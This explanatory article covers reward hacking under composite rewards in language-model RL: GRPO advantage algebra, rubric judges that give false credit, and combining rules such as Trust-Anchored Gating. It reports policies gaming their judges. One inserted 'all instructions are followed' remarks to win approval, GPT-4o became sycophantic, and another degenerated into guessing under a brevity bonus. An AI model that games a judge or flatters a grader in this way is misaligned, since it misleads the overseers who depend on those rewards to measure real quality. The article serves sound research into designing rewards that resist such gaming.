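# Optimization pressure on the weakest judged term of a composite reward

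## Rewards that mix program checks with a judge's verdicts

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Often a fixed rule computes the reward from several separate terms, and the result is called a composite reward. For example, a coding model might get some of its reward for passing unit tests, some for a correct explanation and the rest for handling unusual inputs.

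The terms of a composite reward are seldom equally reliable. A program can run the tests and report whether they pass, but another language model usually has to judge whether an explanation is correct, and it is sometimes wrong. One claim is that training shifts effort toward whichever term is easiest to inflate, usually a weakly judged one. Inflating a term means raising its score without raising the quality it stands for, and the easiest term to inflate is the one that yields the most extra reward for a given small change in the model's behaviour. Rival explanations are that the damage comes from the formula that combines the terms, or that it occurs in qualities that no term measures.

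### How the reward changes the model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. At each step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, usually several times each, since it picks its words partly at random and so its answers vary. DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). That comes to about 5.3 million scored answers.

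That run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* and that later work on composite rewards has largely adopted. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO simply compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. If the G answers to a prompt earn rewards r_1 to r_G, answer i has the advantage

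A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Other parts of the objective limit how far the policy can move.

Only reward differences within the group affect the update here, so if every answer to a prompt gets the same score on one term of a sum, that term drops out and the other terms decide the update. Every word of an answer also receives the same advantage, so a good score for the explanation reinforces the code that came with it, and vice versa.

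### Why designers add judged terms

A hard-checked term has a value that a program computes exactly. In DeepSeek-AI's runs, the policy had to give the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could check it against the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code on test cases. A judged term takes its value from a learned model, called the training judge. This may be a reward model fitted to preferences between pairs of answers, or a general-purpose language model prompted with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the explanation is correct.

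Many goals have no exact test. Nobody can write a program that decides whether medical advice is accurate, complete and safe for the patient who asked. Where an exact test exists, it may still miss much of what matters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, notes that a check on the final answer does not measure the quality of the reasoning behind it. It also describes work in which combining exact rewards for closed problems with judged rewards for open questions worked better than either kind alone.

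DeepSeek-R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, was trained with a mixed reward of this kind. On general prompts, a reward model scored helpfulness or safety, while programs scored the format and the share of the reasoning written in the target language. DeepSeek-AI limited its use of judged rewards to avoid reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the intended goal stagnates or suffers. It used no learned reward models on reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies exploit them, and in the last stage of training it used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

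### The rubric reward

For tasks without an exact test, a common recipe is the rubric, a weighted list of requirements for an answer. Each item on the list is a criterion. Evaluators already used rubrics to grade finished models: physicians wrote them for HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 clinical conversations. The training recipe goes back to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), who in *Rubrics as Rewards* turned such lists into a reward for reinforcement learning. For each prompt they had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria with a reference answer in view. During training another model, gpt-4o-mini, judged the policy's answers. Write c_j = 1 if the judge finds criterion j satisfied and c_j = 0 if it does not, and let w_j be the criterion's weight. The reward is then the weighted share of satisfied criteria:

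R = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. A single exact check is a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also allows negative weights for undesirable properties and rewards the policy for avoiding them.

One of the medical prompts in Gunjal and colleagues' data is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three others are important, one is optional, and one covers a pitfall, the risk of overcorrection. When Gunjal and colleagues trained with the formula above, they weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7,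 optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9, for a total of 5.3 on this rubric. An answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose therefore earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, even though the question was about the dose. One of the important criteria requires the answer to show that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780. A program could check for that figure, but in this recipe the judge assesses every criterion, including this one.

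The best variant beat training on a judge's direct 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because gpt-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the answers. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result. In the best variant, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which replaced the explicit weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues considered the weighted sum easier to interpret and control, but sometimes brittle.

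### A judge as an ordinary condition

Formal task specifications can use a judge to decide whether their conditions hold. A reward machine, for example, is a small automaton that tracks an agent's progress through a task. Each arrow between its states carries a logical condition, such as "drawer unlocked AND drawer open", and a reward for meeting it. Engineers have usually had to write the check for whether "drawer open" is true at a given moment by hand for every environment. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which looks at an image of the scene and reports which conditions hold.

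A specification for a coding task can do the same:

`tests_pass AND judge("the explanation is correct")`

Program checks and a judge's verdicts are both true or false, but a program computes the checks, while a learned model guesses the verdicts. Parac and colleagues treat their model as a "noisy labelling function". They estimate from labelled examples how often it is right and wrong about each condition, and they track a probability for each state of the automaton, whereas a standard reward machine commits to one state. The rubric formula has no such correction, so a mistaken verdict counts in full. Conditions can also be graded, as in *RM-VLM*, which combines estimates between 0 and 1 of how close the agent is to meeting each condition by taking the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR.

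Working libraries offer the same interchangeability. OpenEnv is an open-source library for building the environments in which models train. In its tutorial, Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, every reward component is an object that takes the model's action and the environment's response and returns a number. (OpenEnv calls all such objects rubrics, a wider use of the word than the one above.) `TestsPassRubric` returns the fraction of tests passed. `LLMJudge` sends a prompt to a language model and extracts a number from the reply; the tutorial recommends it where a criterion is "too subjective for a handwritten heuristic". Containers then join the components without regard to their origin. `WeightedSum` averages them, `Gate` returns zero if a score falls below a threshold, and `Sequential` runs components in order and stops at the first zero. The coding condition above becomes

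`Sequential(Gate(TestsPassRubric(), threshold=1.0), explanation_judge)`

which calls the judge only if every test passes, and so saves money as well.

The tutorial's sample judge shows how easily a judged term can go wrong. Its prompt asks for a clarity rating from 0 to 10, and a comment in the code describes then clamping the rating to between 0 and 1. Taken literally, that gives every rating from 1 to 10 full marks. A developer would have to inspect the separate component scores, which OpenEnv records, to notice this.

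OpenAI's *Graders* documents a similar language for fine-tuning. Developers define string comparisons, Python functions or model graders, name each one, and combine their scores in a formula that can use arithmetic, `min` and `max`. OpenAI advises using a language model as judge "when code falls short". Prime Intellect, another company with a training library, documents a group that combines a correctness test and a performance measurement with a judge of code style.

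These tools are changing quickly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the Evals platform and its graders, and gives a separate timetable for fine-tuning. Hugging Face announced in *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) that OpenEnv would become a protocol layer and leave defining rewards to specialised libraries.

### Combining rules and a running example

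In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) define the combining rule as any function that turns a list of reward terms into a single number, and argue that a bad choice of rule can cause hacking by itself. A weighted sum multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results. A minimum takes the lowest term as the score. A gate counts one term only when another is satisfied, for instance by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct.

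Take an invented example. A model writes code with an explanation and earns

R = 0.5 T + 0.3 J1 + 0.2 J2

T is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. J1 and J2 are the judge's verdicts, also 0 or 1, on "the explanation is correct" and "edge cases are handled", respectively. Edge cases are unusual inputs such as an empty list. Suppose the policy produces four answers to one prompt. The gate in the last column multiplies the weighted sum by T.

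| Answer | T | J1 | J2 | Weighted sum | Minimum | Gate on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, code that fails its tests (D) gets the same reward as working code that the judge faulted on both criteria (C). The group's mean reward is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so GRPO gives A an advantage of 1.41, B 0.47, and C and D −0.94 each.

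### False credit and the reference judge

Suppose that C's explanation is wrong but the judge accepts it. This is false credit, where the judge marks a term satisfied when it is not. C's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and its advantage from −0.94 to +0.14, so an update that would have made the faulty explanation less likely now makes it more likely. B's correct explanation earns no more than C's wrong one, and B's advantage drops from 0.47 to 0.14.

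The tests cannot detect the mistake, because T is 1 either way. To look for false credit, researchers grade the same answers again with a reference judge, a stronger model or panel used only for evaluation. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they call a stronger reference rather than ground truth. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

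Before any training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the panel's majority vote. gpt-4o-mini gave credit that the panel refused on 10.3% of criteria for medical prompts and 19.8% for science prompts. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did so on 4.8% and 5.5%. The worst candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, over-credited 37.1% of the medical criteria and wrongly refused credit on only 1.0%, so nearly all its errors favoured the answer.

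Weak judges stay in use because stronger ones cost more. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge is again gpt-4o-mini, and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much. The training judge has to grade every answer at every step, while the reference judge grades a fixed test set once every 20 steps.

Published rates of false credit are not always comparable. Yang and colleagues report the fraction of criteria that the training judge marks satisfied but the reference judge rejects. Once training is under way, Mahmoud and colleagues count only criteria that the training judge has begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, and they weight these criteria as the rubric does. They call a credit incorrect only if all three panel members reject it. They describe the result as a lower bound on the true rate, which assumes that the panel members,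 all frontier models, seldom reject the same criterion by mistake.

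## The view that effort flows to the cheapest judged term

On this view, judges' mistakes do not average out over millions of answers, because an answer that scores higher because of a mistake leads to more answers that benefit from the same mistake. "Effort" is a metaphor for how the policy changes. Each update can move the policy only a short way, and the view is a claim about the direction of that movement.

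### True satisfaction plus judge error

Take J1, the verdict on "the explanation is correct" in the running example. Let S1 be 1 if the explanation really is correct and 0 if it is not, and let E1 be the judge's error. Then J1 = S1 + E1, where E1 is 1 for false credit, −1 when the judge refuses credit that the answer deserves, and 0 when the judge is right. With the same split for J2, the reward becomes

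R = 0.5 T + 0.3 (S1 + E1) + 0.2 (S2 + E2)

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a theoretical paper on faulty rewards, uses the same kind of split, with a true utility V and an error X.

The training algorithm receives only the total R, so nothing in the update favours S1 over E1. Which one grows depends on how easily the current policy can raise each.

A small calculation makes "easily" more precise. Suppose a habit appears in a fraction q of the policy's answers, and answers with the habit receive d more reward on average than answers without it. Making the habit slightly more likely then raises the expected reward at a rate of q(1 − q)d per unit of log-odds, the scale on which language models adjust their probabilities. So a habit spreads quickly if it adds a lot of reward and the policy already shows it fairly often. The rate is the same whether the extra reward comes from S1 or E1.

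Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result for single rewards. Reward variance measures how far a reward separates the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. The lower the variance, the longer training must take to raise the expected reward by a given amount. For a simplified type of policy, they show that training on a perfectly accurate reward with low variance can be arbitrarily slower than training on a very inaccurate one with high variance. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward sometimes led to better performance than training on the true reward. These results support the idea that training depends on how the reward differs among outputs the policy is likely to produce. They also mean that a judge with many errors can still be useful for training, so errors alone do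 not show that a judge is harmful.

### The cheapest term and the weakest term

In the running example, training could strengthen three habits. One is writing a careful fix that makes the tests pass. Another is ending with a confident summary that leads the judge to accept a wrong explanation. The third is listing edge cases, which wins the judge's approval on J2 whether or not the code handles them. Suppose each habit changes its own term from 0 to 1 and has no other effect.

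| Term | Habit | Share of answers with it | Rise in the term's score | Weight | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Careful fix | 2% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| J1 | Confident summary | 11% | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| J2 | List of edge cases | 4% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

A small change in the policy toward the confident summary raises the reward three times as much as an equal change toward the fix, although T has the largest weight. Each update moves the policy in all three directions at once, in proportion to their gains. If the directions are independent, each direction's contribution to the reward increase is proportional to the square of its gain, and about 85% of the early increase comes from J1. A designer who watched only the total reward would think training was going well.

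J1 is the cheapest term here, but it need not be the weakest, which is the term with the most false credit available. Suppose the judge would approve any answer on J2 if it came with a twenty-row table of edge cases, while on J1 the confident summary works for only half of wrong explanations. J2 is then the weaker term. But if the policy writes such a table in one answer out of a thousand, the tables add only 0.0002 to the push, and J1 still grows much faster.

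An error rate measured on a fixed set of answers is therefore not enough to determine which term training will inflate. Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% false credit for gpt-4o-mini on medical criteria, which measures how often that judge was too generous but not whether the policy can cause it to be. If a judge accepted one in five wrong explanations purely at random, it would add noise to training, but no habit would earn more reward than another, so d would be zero.

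The term that is easiest to raise need not be a judged one. *COPO* (2025) describes policies that learn the required format quickly and neglect correctness, though a program can check both. Judged terms are probably the easiest more often, because their scores can rise through false credit as well as real improvement. The score of a hard-checked term rises only through real improvement, unless the check has gaps.

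### When every answer passes the tests

So far the weights have offered some protection, since a large enough weight on T would put the fix ahead. Under GRPO this protection can disappear. Suppose that all four answers to a prompt pass the tests, and that they differ only on one judged term of weight w, which the judge credits in a single answer. The rewards are 0.5 + w for that answer and 0.5 for the other three. The mean is 0.5 + w/4, so the credited answer lies 3w/4 above it and the others w/4 below. The standard deviation is √3 w/4, or about 0.433w. The advantages are

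(3w/4) / (0.433w) ≈ 1.73 and (−w/4) / (0.433w) ≈ −0.58

Subtracting the mean has removed T, and dividing by the standard deviation has removed w. A judged term with a weight of 0.1 produces the same update as one with a weight of 1. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation slightly differently and get 1.5 and −0.5, but w cancels there too.)

If the credit was false, the wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the 1.41 that answer A got in the earlier example for passing the tests and satisfying both judged terms. The effect grows with the size of the group. One credited answer among 16 has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87. *GDPO* (2026) illustrates the same loss of information with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. There are six possible pairs of total rewards, but GRPO turns them into only two patterns of advantages, because the better answer gets the same value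 whether it leads by one point or two.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested this rescaling on agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Completing a task earned 10 and failing earned 0. Wang added a small reward for correctly predicting the next observation, multiplied by a coefficient λ. Often every attempt in a group failed, so the task reward cancelled out and only small terms separated the attempts. Wang shows that λ then drops out of the advantage as long as the prediction reward accounts for most of the remaining spread. Runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed to final success rates of 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

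This is good evidence for the algebra but weaker evidence for the view as a whole. The argument above concerns a judge and groups of successes, whereas a program scored Wang's small term and the groups consisted of failures.

The change is gradual on most prompts, which are neither hopeless nor fully solved. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive the correlation between each term of a summed reward and the advantage when the group is large. If the terms are uncorrelated with one another, this correlation equals the standard deviation of the weighted term divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. The table applies their formula to the running example, assuming that J1 and J2 are each satisfied in half of the answers.

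| Share of answers that pass the tests | Correlation of T with the advantage | J1 | J2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

T and J1 have equal influence at a pass rate of 90%. Above that rate, the judge's verdict on the explanation matters more than the tests, even though the weights are unchanged. *CorrGRPO* (2026) traces the same process through the denominator of the advantage, which depends on the variance of every term and on how the terms vary together. While T varies a lot, it makes the denominator large, which reduces the contribution of the judged terms. As the policy masters the tests, the denominator shrinks and that contribution grows.

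Solved groups are common in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% accuracy on the easier problems in a standard maths collection. If each answer had an independent 95% chance of being right, 44% of groups of 16 would contain only right answers. R1-Zero's reward had no judged term, but if it had included one, that term would have determined which answers in those groups were favoured.

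Ichihara and colleagues propose normalising each term separately before adding the terms up, which stops a term from dominating just because its scores vary more. Normalising cannot restore the signal from a term on which every answer gets the same score. It also cancels the original weights in every group, so a designer who gave a doubtful judge a small weight would lose that safeguard.

### Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort

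Economists studied a similar problem long before language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them only badly. With two tasks, the worker chooses efforts t1 and t2 at a personal cost C(t1, t2). The employer sees the noisy measures x1 = t1 + ε1 and x2 = t2 + ε2 and pays a wage of α1 x1 + α2 x2 + β. The noise averages out to zero, so the worker chooses the efforts that maximise

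α1 t1 + α2 t2 − C(t1, t2)

For their main results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the worker's cost depends only on the total time spent on the two tasks, t1 + t2. An hour on one task is then as tiring as an hour on the other, so a worker who is paid more for the first task has no reason to spend any time on the second.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's attention away from the details. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. Similarly, they argue that paying teachers by test results may discourage them from teaching curiosity and creative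 thinking.

In these examples effort moves towards the well-measured task, which looks like the opposite of the claim about judged terms. The difference arises because Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer ties little or no pay to a bad measure, and the worker cannot influence the noise in it. A composite reward, by contrast, counts a judged term at its full weight even when the judge is poor, and the policy's output affects the judge's errors.

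The two accounts are compatible if inflating J1 is treated as a separate task that earns reward but produces nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this. They mention manipulation of accounting figures and note that a worker's ability to manipulate the measure could replace random noise in their model. One of their footnotes describes a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

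The assumption about how much effort each improvement takes is harder to carry over. A policy does not get tired, and a confident summary need not make its code worse. The terms can still compete in looser ways, because an answer has a maximum length and many training methods penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point. But these limits do not make an improvement in one term take exactly as much effort as an improvement in another. The marginal-gain argument by itself therefore shows only that J1's score will rise fastest. T will stagnate or fall only if something makes the two compete.

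Within a single judged term, however, finding a way to fool the judge automatically weakens the incentive to be correct. Suppose the judge always accepts correct explanations, and a correct explanation at first earns 0.3 more than a wrong one. If wrong explanations with a confident summary then get through 80% of the time, a correct one earns only 0.06 more than they do on average. The incentive to explain correctly has fallen by four fifths, regardless of how much effort either kind of explanation takes.

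### What developers have reported

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

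This resembles the running example, since agreeing with a user is a small change that can win approval at once, whether or not the answer is good. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI published no weights or separate curves for the reward signals. OpenAI's wording also fits the simpler explanation that any new term dilutes the old ones. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, adding an uncorrelated term with the same spread to a single reward would lower that reward's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.71, even if the new term were perfectly accurate.

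OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to outputs without that personality.

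Comparing outputs for the same task comes close to measuring d, the extra reward that a habit earns. OpenAI does not describe how it computed the Nerdy reward, though a program can hardly check a playful style exactly. The case shows how an easy word choice can raise a style score, but not that scores on other terms fell, so it supports the part of the argument about false credit better than the part about shifting effort.

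*DeepSeek-R1* shows something closer to a shift, in a training curve where the helpfulness reward model's score rises while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, falls. DeepSeek-AI attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model, which can lead the policy towards answers that the reward model rates highly and people do not. This happened even though the developers had asked the labelling model to compare each pair of answers four times with the order randomised, and had kept preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths to prevent a bias towards long ones.

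The curve is limited evidence because DeepSeek-AI does not state whether that run also rewarded the policy for passing tests. If it did not, no hard-checked term was competing for the policy's effort, and the run shows only a neglected skill getting worse. For reasoning tasks, the company also had practical reasons to avoid learned reward models, which would have needed resource-intensive retraining and complicated the training process. More generally, the company warns that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit the longer training continues.

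Results from the finished model suggest that a short exposure to preference-based rewards can be safe. The last stage of training, which used these rewards for its final 400 steps, raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model grades open-ended answers, from 62.1 to 87.6. Accuracy on exact tests also rose slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems and from 64.6% to 65.9% on a coding benchmark. That stage kept the program-checked rewards for reasoning prompts, which may have protected those skills, or 400 steps may have been too few to do damage.

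The plainest example of a policy that learned to influence its judge comes from Meta. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with another language model checking each answer against a rubric. Early in their experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. In one example, a user wants number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy follows most of the jokes with a bracketed note explaining which requirements the joke meets. It then announces a revision, prints the whole set again and continues writing.

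He et al. gave a reward of 1 only if the judge accepted every criterion, so the weighted sum in the running example does not apply. Under this rule, a remark that influences the judge on every criterion at once is especially valuable. Suppose a rubric has seven criteria and the judge accepts each independently with probability 0.8. The expected reward is 0.8 to the seventh power, or 0.21. Raising one criterion's probability to 0.85 adds 0.013. A sentence of self-praise that raises all seven to 0.85 adds 0.11, over eight times as much, without the policy having to improve anything the user asked for.

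The remedy fits this reading. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one asking whether the answer was free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations and the other whether it was complete. An answer could now lose its entire reward for praising itself. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, and that fine-tuning the judge on human gradings also helped. They support these claims with examples but give no counts of how often the behaviour occurred. Because a judge scored every criterion in the reward, the experiment cannot show a shift of effort away from a hard-checked term.

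### Conditions under which the argument fails

The running example assumes that each habit affects only one term, but real skills often affect several. A policy that understands its code well enough to fix it may also explain it better. If the careful fix raised true satisfaction of J1 by 0.08 as well as raising T by 0.02, its gain would be 0.010 + 0.024 = 0.034, which is more than the 0.030 from the confident summary, so the honest route would be the easiest way to raise the reward. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding the measurable task is stronger when effort on one task makes the other easier.

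The policy also has to find an error before training can reinforce it. Suppose the judge accepts any answer containing a strange phrase, and the policy produces that phrase once in a million answers. A run as long as R1-Zero's, with its 5.3 million scored answers, would produce it about five times. With q this small, almost any honest improvement offers a larger gain. The judge and the criterion, as well as the policy, determine which errors are easy to find.

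The gain from the confident summary also shrinks once more than half of the answers include it, because the factor q(1 − q) peaks at half and falls to zero when all of them do. If T's gain stayed at 0.010, the summary would still offer the larger gain until about 97% of the answers included it. After that, J1 would cancel from the advantage just as T does in a solved group. J1's score would stop rising, but nothing in the reward would remove the summaries or favour correct explanations over wrong ones that use them.

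The possible size of the errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers policies that maximise a faulty reward minus a penalty for moving away from their starting point. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not too rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no gain in true utility. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, the best policy gains utility, and weakening the penalty can make that gain arbitrarily large.

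A yes-or-no verdict rules out the heavy-tailed case, because its error can never exceed 1. But it does not meet the condition for the reassuring result either, because the error depends on whether the answer actually satisfies the criterion. A judge can give false credit only to an answer that does not. For a composite reward with such verdicts, the outcome depends on the comparison in the running example between how much reward the policy can reach by satisfying a criterion and how much it can reach by appearing to satisfy it.

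## The view that the combining rule is at fault

According to the rival view, the fault lies in the combining rule, which lets reward from an easy term make up for reward lost on a hard one, so an easy term can dominate training even when every term is accurate. For example, a program can count the words in an answer without error, but if part of the reward depends on brevity, training may still teach the policy to sacrifice correctness for brevity, which is easier to achieve.

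Under both views, training favours the term that is easiest to raise. Developers should improve the judge if its errors cause the problem, but they should change the combining rule if that is the cause, because a perfect judge would not help.

### Two terms and three kinds of answer

Li and colleagues prove a version of the claim in a small model with a primary term P, such as correctness, and an auxiliary term A, such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. For a given prompt, the policy chooses among three actions, one of which earns nothing. The easy action always earns A and also earns P with probability η (eta). The hard action earns both terms with the same probability η. Otherwise, it earns P alone with probability ρ (rho) or else nothing. So η measures how compatible the two terms are, and ρ measures how reliably the policy succeeds at the hard task when it cannot earn both.

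With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes have these probabilities:

| Action | Both terms | P only | A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 |

A combining rule f(P, A) is symmetric if swapping the two terms leaves the score unchanged, as in an unweighted sum. Both actions earn f(1,1) in a share η of cases. In the remaining cases the easy action always satisfies exactly one term, while the hard action does so only with probability ρ. The easy action therefore leads in expected reward by

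(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

If f is the average of the two terms, the easy action earns 0.550 and the hard one 0.505, so the easy action leads by 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045, although it is correct 10% of the time and the hard one 91%. On a more difficult task with ρ = 0.3, the lead grows to 0.315.

Li and colleagues then prove that GRPO's probability of choosing the easy action approaches 1, whatever policy it starts from. The theorem covers every symmetric rule that scores one satisfied term above none and never lowers the score when a further term is satisfied. It assumes that η and ρ are below 1, and it models the average update instead of random samples. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% probability of choosing the hard action and a 5% probability of choosing the easy one. Training first raises the hard action's probability and later reduces it towards 0. If the designer's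 true goal is 0.9P + 0.1A, the final policy is worth 0.19, while the hard action would have been worth 0.83.

Whether this outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. If the true goal gives P a weight w_P and A a smaller weight w_A, the easy action is wrong only when ρ w_P exceeds w_A. If the designer values both terms almost equally and the policy seldom solves the task, the designer should be content with the easy action.

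The theorem also describes the long-run outcome of training, which real runs may not reach. From the start just described, GRPO needs 10,235 updates to bring the easy action to 99%, and with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, Li and colleagues found a start from which it needs a million. The model leaves out learning too, since its ρ never rises and it has no action that reliably satisfies both terms. A policy that learned to be both correct and brief 60% of the time would earn at least 0.60 under the average, more than the easy action's 0.55.

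### A gate as the remedy

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes the rule asymmetric. One term serves as the anchor, and the others count only when an answer satisfies it. For an anchor P and further terms A_1 to A_k with weights λ_1 to λ_k, the reward is

R = P × (1 + λ_1 A_1 + … + λ_k A_k) / (1 + λ_1 + … + λ_k)

With a single further term and λ = 1, a correct, brief answer scores 1, a correct but long one scores 0.5, and a wrong one scores 0. In the numerical example, the easy action now has a reward of 0.10 and the hard one 0.505. A second theorem shows that training converges on the hard action from any starting point whenever λ and ρ are both positive. The gate in the running example has the same form. With T as the anchor and weights of 0.6 for J1 and 0.4 for J2, the reward is T × (0.5 + 0.3 J1 + 0.2 J2).

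### Training with a bonus for brevity

To test the theory on language models, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems for 500 steps. A program checked the final answer, and a second program gave a bonus to answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They measured pass@4, the share of unseen problems for which at least one of four answers is correct.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Mean length (tokens) | Accuracy of single answers | Share under 200 tokens | Correct and under 200 |
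|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.118 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 1.000 | 0.207 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 | 1.000 | 0.205 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.438 | 0.705 | 0.332 |

(The untrained model scores so low probably because answers stopped at 512 tokens and it seldom finished in time.)

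When trained with the sum, the weights or the minimum, the policy stopped reasoning and printed only a guess. Asked for the remainder of 46 to the power 925 divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the sum used eight tokens to give the answer 1, when the correct answer is 4. The gate kept most of the accuracy and cut the output length by 44% compared with training on correctness alone.

These figures also show how far the formulas themselves are at fault. The equal sum, halved to run from 0 to 1, gives the guessing policy the highest score, consistent with the theory. Guessing scores 0.60, the gate-trained policy 0.57 and the correctness-only policy 0.35. But under the 0.9/0.1 weights, the policy trained on those weights scores 0.28, while the gate-trained policy scores 0.46 and the correctness-only policy 0.47. Under the minimum, the policy trained on it scores 0.21 and the gate-trained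 policy 0.33. For these two rules, training ended on a policy that scored poorly by the rule it was trained on, although the same model could reach a better one.

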